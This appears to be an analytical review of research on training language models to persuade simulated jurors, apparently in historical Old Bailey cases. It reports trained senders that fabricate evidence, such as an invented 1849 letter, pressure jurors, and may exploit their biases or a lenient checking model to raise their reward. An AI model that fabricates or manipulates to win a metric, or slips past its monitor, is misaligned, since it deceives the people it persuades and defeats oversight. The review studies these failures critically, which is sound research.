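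Wei and colleagues plausibly take the rising error rate as a sign that training weakened the models' ability to recognise fabrications. But the rate counts only false claims, so it would also rise if a model became more likely to answer "true" to any claim. The in-role answers are even harder to interpret, because a sender still trying to win has a reason to tell the judge that its evidence is real.

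So the probes don't show whether the failure was adversarial. A sender that calls a claim false when asked directly may not have considered whether the claim was true while writing it. The probes also don't show that the senders had aims besides the reward, so causal failure remains the better description.

### What the corrections reveal about the cause

Wei and colleagues tried several corrections, and the differences in how well they worked are better evidence about the cause than the probes are.

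The guidance prompt defined all 42 strategies and prohibited the 11 misaligned ones. For the clean demonstrations, the researchers set aside 200 training cases and had either the sender itself or GPT-5.4-mini argue them. From each source, they kept 614 conversations in which the checking model found no misaligned strategy, and they fine-tuned the senders on these before reinforcement learning. The penalty subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each misaligned strategy the checking model found.

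The table shows the percentage change in misaligned strategies per game and, for the penalties, in belief shift.

| Correction | Strategies, 4B | Strategies, 8B | Belief shift, 4B | Belief shift, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance, before reinforcement learning | −6.2 | −13.8 | | |
| Guidance and own demonstrations, before reinforcement learning | −19.2 | −27.2 | | |
| Guidance and GPT-5.4-mini demonstrations, before reinforcement learning | −45.1 | −16.4 | | |
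| Guidance and penalty, after 200 steps | −56.7 | −55.3 | +27.3 | +26.0 |
| Guidance, GPT-5.4-mini demonstrations and penalty, after 200 steps | −72.1 | −60.5 | +31.0 | +48.5 |

Wei and colleagues don't state the baselines explicitly. For the first three rows, the baseline is probably the same model under the ordinary prompt, before reinforcement learning. For the last two, it is probably the model at the start of its penalised training. If the last two reductions were instead relative to training without a penalty, they would be less impressive, because that training had raised the number of strategies by at least 25 percent. A 56.7 percent cut from there would leave Qwen3-4B at most 46 percent below its original level.

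Guidance and demonstrations worked at first, but the senders quickly returned to misaligned strategies once reinforcement learning began. Those trained on GPT-5.4-mini's demonstrations remained somewhat better than the others after the same number of steps. In one conversation under the guidance prompt, Qwen3-4B wrote in its reasoning that it would make no false claims. It then told the juror about a letter dated 1 November 1849 that appears nowhere in the evidence. It said the letter was from a week before the assault, which took place on 3 November.

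Teaching the senders to detect fabrications didn't help much either. The researchers trained them to tell real evidence from fabrications, including real items with one detail changed, while still rewarding belief shift. The senders became nearly perfect at telling them apart, but used almost as many misaligned strategies per game as models trained for 100 steps on belief shift alone. The penalty, by contrast, reduced misaligned strategies without making the senders much better at recognising fabrications.

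Ignorance therefore wasn't the main problem. A sender that fabricated only because it didn't know the rules, or couldn't tell what was in the evidence, should have improved when it learned these things. Only the change to the reward produced a lasting correction, as causal failure predicts. Fabrication raised the metric without adding any real evidence, so it remained worthwhile until the penalty outweighed the gain.

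The penalty is also the correction for which Wei and colleagues report a clear loss of persuasion. If the gains in the table are measured from the original shifts of 0.49 and 0.37, the penalised models reached about 0.62 and 0.47, compared with 0.86 for the models trained without a penalty. With GPT-5.4-mini's demonstrations added, they reached about 0.64 and 0.55. These are rough estimates, since guidance and demonstrations may have changed the starting points. Some of the lost persuasion came from false evidence, so an evaluator who wants models to persuade with good reasons would not count that part as a loss.

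Most of the improvement came from reducing coercive strategies, such as dictating the verdict. False information and misrepresentation were harder to remove, perhaps partly because of how the penalty was designed. A strategy is worth using only if it raises the final belief by more than 0.3, but the penalty is the same for six fabrications as for one. A sender that has already invented a witness can therefore add a letter and an expert without increasing the penalty. Penalizing each fabricated claim would remove the incentive to add more.

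### False evidence and errors of weighing

Fabrication and pressure increased most in this study, and neither is the same as bias exploitation. The receiver's prompt stated that the prosecutor might reveal only part of the evidence, but that whatever the prosecutor revealed was "always true". The receiver also had no list of evidence to check. A juror in that position should become much more confident of guilt after hearing of a handwritten confession.

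The size of the shift doesn't show an error either. Moving from 10 to 96 percent, a shift of 0.86, requires a likelihood ratio of 216, while the untrained Qwen3-4B's shift of 0.49 requires only about 13. The real evidence was the same before and after training, so it is unlikely to account for the whole difference. But a genuine confession could, and the receiver had instructions to treat the confession as genuine.

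The surveillance video is a better candidate for an error of weighing, because a juror who knows anything about the period should find it absurd. But the assurance that all the evidence was true gave the receiver a reason to accept the video anyway. Researchers could measure the effect of the assurance by repeating the test without it.

The clearest sign of an error is in a conversation with no obvious fabrications. Wei and colleagues show how Qwen3-4B argued the stolen-bag case after training with guidance, demonstrations and the penalty. In the first round, it told the juror that a constable had found the clothes under a bed in the back room and that both men had denied seeing the bag. It also mentioned the locked door and an incriminating remark by Gutteridge. The juror moved from 10 to 35 percent. In the second round, it repeated the same facts in different words, and the juror moved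 to 82 percent.

Going from 35 to 82 percent requires a likelihood ratio of about 8.5. A better explanation of the facts might justify some movement, but the juror seems largely to have counted the same evidence twice. The sender also left out Mrs Ackerman's testimony that she had carried the bag into the front room herself. This is only one conversation, which the researchers chose to illustrate improved behaviour, but it shows why an auditor who finds no fabrication can't conclude that the sender didn't exploit the juror's biases.

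### Biases on the approved list

Wei and colleagues' classification of strategies makes this kind of exploitation hard to detect, because several of their 31 aligned strategies can work through errors of weighing. These include priming with small cues, framing a message in terms of gains or losses, and anchoring, which they define as using the first piece of information as a reference point. Another, called confirmation bias, presents information that fits what the receiver already believes.

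These labels come largely from an earlier taxonomy by Zeng and colleagues, which had a category for exploiting people's vulnerabilities or insecurities. Wei and colleagues replaced that category with three others: belief coercion, impersonating an authority, and misstating the rules of the decision. The new categories suit a courtroom and are probably easier for a model to identify, but none of them records whether the receiver made a predictable error.

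The guidance prompt expressly permits the 31 aligned strategies, and the penalty doesn't apply to them. A sender can therefore avoid the penalty by using anchoring instead of fabrication, and the results would count this as better alignment. The study doesn't show that the senders made this switch on a large scale, but the count of misaligned strategies couldn't reveal it if they had.

The labels also separate strategies that may work in the same way. Opening with a high figure is anchoring, which is allowed, while telling the juror that the probability of guilt is over 90 percent is belief coercion, which is forbidden. Either may move the juror toward the number. An evaluator who cares about bias exploitation should measure that shift regardless of the strategy's label and compare it with the change the evidence warrants.

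Some of the approved strategies can be legitimate. Presenting the strongest evidence first can help a juror follow a case, and describing a loss as a loss can be accurate. This is a good reason not to forbid these strategies outright, but not a reason to assume they are harmless.

### A weakness of jurors or of language models

The receiver and the checking model are copies of the same model, so a style of argument that persuades the receiver might also make the checking model more lenient. The senders with a penalty had an incentive to find such a style. Part of the measured improvement could come from misconduct that the checking model did not detect.

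Wei and colleagues had doctoral students in language processing review the checking model's verdicts on 30 conversations. The students agreed with 95 percent of the verdicts overall and 91 percent for the six most common misaligned strategies. Half of the four model versions in the sample had trained with the penalty, so the high agreement is reassuring about concealment. But the sample included no conversations from the models trained only on belief shift, where fabrication was most common. The students also reviewed existing verdicts instead of making their own first, so they may have agreed too readily.

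The trade-offs between persuasion and misaligned strategies were similar when the researchers used DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the stubborn juror, so the senders had not just learned the quirks of one model. However, two language models can share a weakness that people don't have.

There is some evidence that language models and people respond to different features of an argument. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared models' judgements about whether an argument would change a person's belief with human-verified outcomes, and found only slight agreement. The models gave more weight than people did to signs of credibility and overlap with the topic, and less to novelty and emotional engagement. A model receiver with these tendencies might be unusually easy to persuade by citing an invented forensic expert. A sender trained on people might instead learn to tell moving stories.

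The title of Bozdag and colleagues' *Learning to Persuade Exposes How Easily LLMs Abandon Correct Beliefs* (2026) indicates a related problem. If language models give up correct beliefs too readily, a persuader trained against them can earn rewards for pressure that a person would resist. Wei and colleagues cite the paper among work that distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation. Their own study did not test a receiver that already knew the right answer, so it doesn't measure how often a trained sender would talk such a receiver out of it.

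Yu, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) show in *One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough* that the choice of receiver can matter a great deal. A single language model tends to give a narrow range of responses, and a policy trained against it learns to exploit the most common one. Such policies did poorly with other simulated users and with real people. Training against a group of simulators that were also learning improved success with new simulators by up to 14 percent compared with training against one, and the gain was similar with real users.

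If an effect holds in a new sample of receivers from the same population but shrinks with a different kind of receiver, the sender has probably learned something specific to the original kind. More data from the same simulator would not reveal this.

The senders were also small. The largest one Wei and colleagues trained, Qwen3-14B, has 14 billion parameters and showed a similar pattern. A more capable sender might use the real evidence better, or invent things that are harder to catch.

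### Other rewards for persuasion

Other recent training methods also reward attitude change without checking the reasons for it. *ToMAP* (2025) trained a persuader to choose each argument by how far it would shift the receiver's attitude. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes a system whose reward combined persuasion, emotion, politeness, coherence and non-repetition, and a lie could score well on all five.

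Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, tried to make the receiver more realistic. Their simulated people become more resistant under pressure and stop responding to a strategy that the persuader has repeated more than twice without progress. After each turn, the researchers measured how likely the receiver was to answer yes to three questions: whether the persuader understood the receiver's worries, whether the persuader was persuasive, and whether the receiver was becoming more open to the proposal. The persuader earned a reward when these probabilities rose and another for the final decision.

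The trained persuader won full agreement in 52.5 percent of 120 test scenarios, compared with 35.8 percent for the best version without the turn-by-turn reward and 25.8 percent for the best untrained model. Outright refusal rates were between 4.2 and 10.8 percent for all the systems, so the gain came mostly from conversations that would otherwise have ended without a decision.

A receiver that penalizes pressure and repetition should reduce the reward for belief coercion compared with the Old Bailey games. It reduces the reward for false claims only if the receiver can check them, and none of the three questions is about whether the reasons are true. The researchers also left out questions about unwelcome effects, such as feeling pressured. Liu, Shen and colleagues found that their persuader still worked with other language models as receivers, but Yu and colleagues' results are a reason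 to test it on people before assuming it works on them too.

Cheng and colleagues offer a more direct way to look for bias exploitation, because they can choose the receiver's bias in advance. One of their models of belief updating, which the economist David Grether proposed, can be written in terms of odds:

new odds = (likelihood ratio)^*β* × (old odds)^*α*

If *α* and *β* are both 1, this is Bayes' rule. A receiver with *β* above 1 overreacts to evidence, and one with *α* below 1 gives too little weight to their prior beliefs. The resident who moved from 30 to 70 percent on evidence with a likelihood ratio of three behaved as if her *β* were about 1.5.

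Researchers could train one sender against jurors with *β* = 1 and another against biased jurors with *β* = 1.5, using the same evidence and penalising every fabrication, then test both senders on both kinds of juror. Any sender will move the biased jurors further, so that difference alone would show nothing about training. But if the second sender outperforms the first only with the biased jurors, it has probably learned to exploit their bias.

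Cheng and colleagues ran a version of the first step. Small models trained against several kinds of decision-maker changed beliefs by 2.5 to 12 percent more on average than models trained only against Bayesian ones, even when persuading GPT-5-mini. The models with varied training may have learned to exploit particular biases, or only to argue in a way that works on more kinds of decision-maker. The average gain doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but comparing the gains for each kind of decision-maker could.
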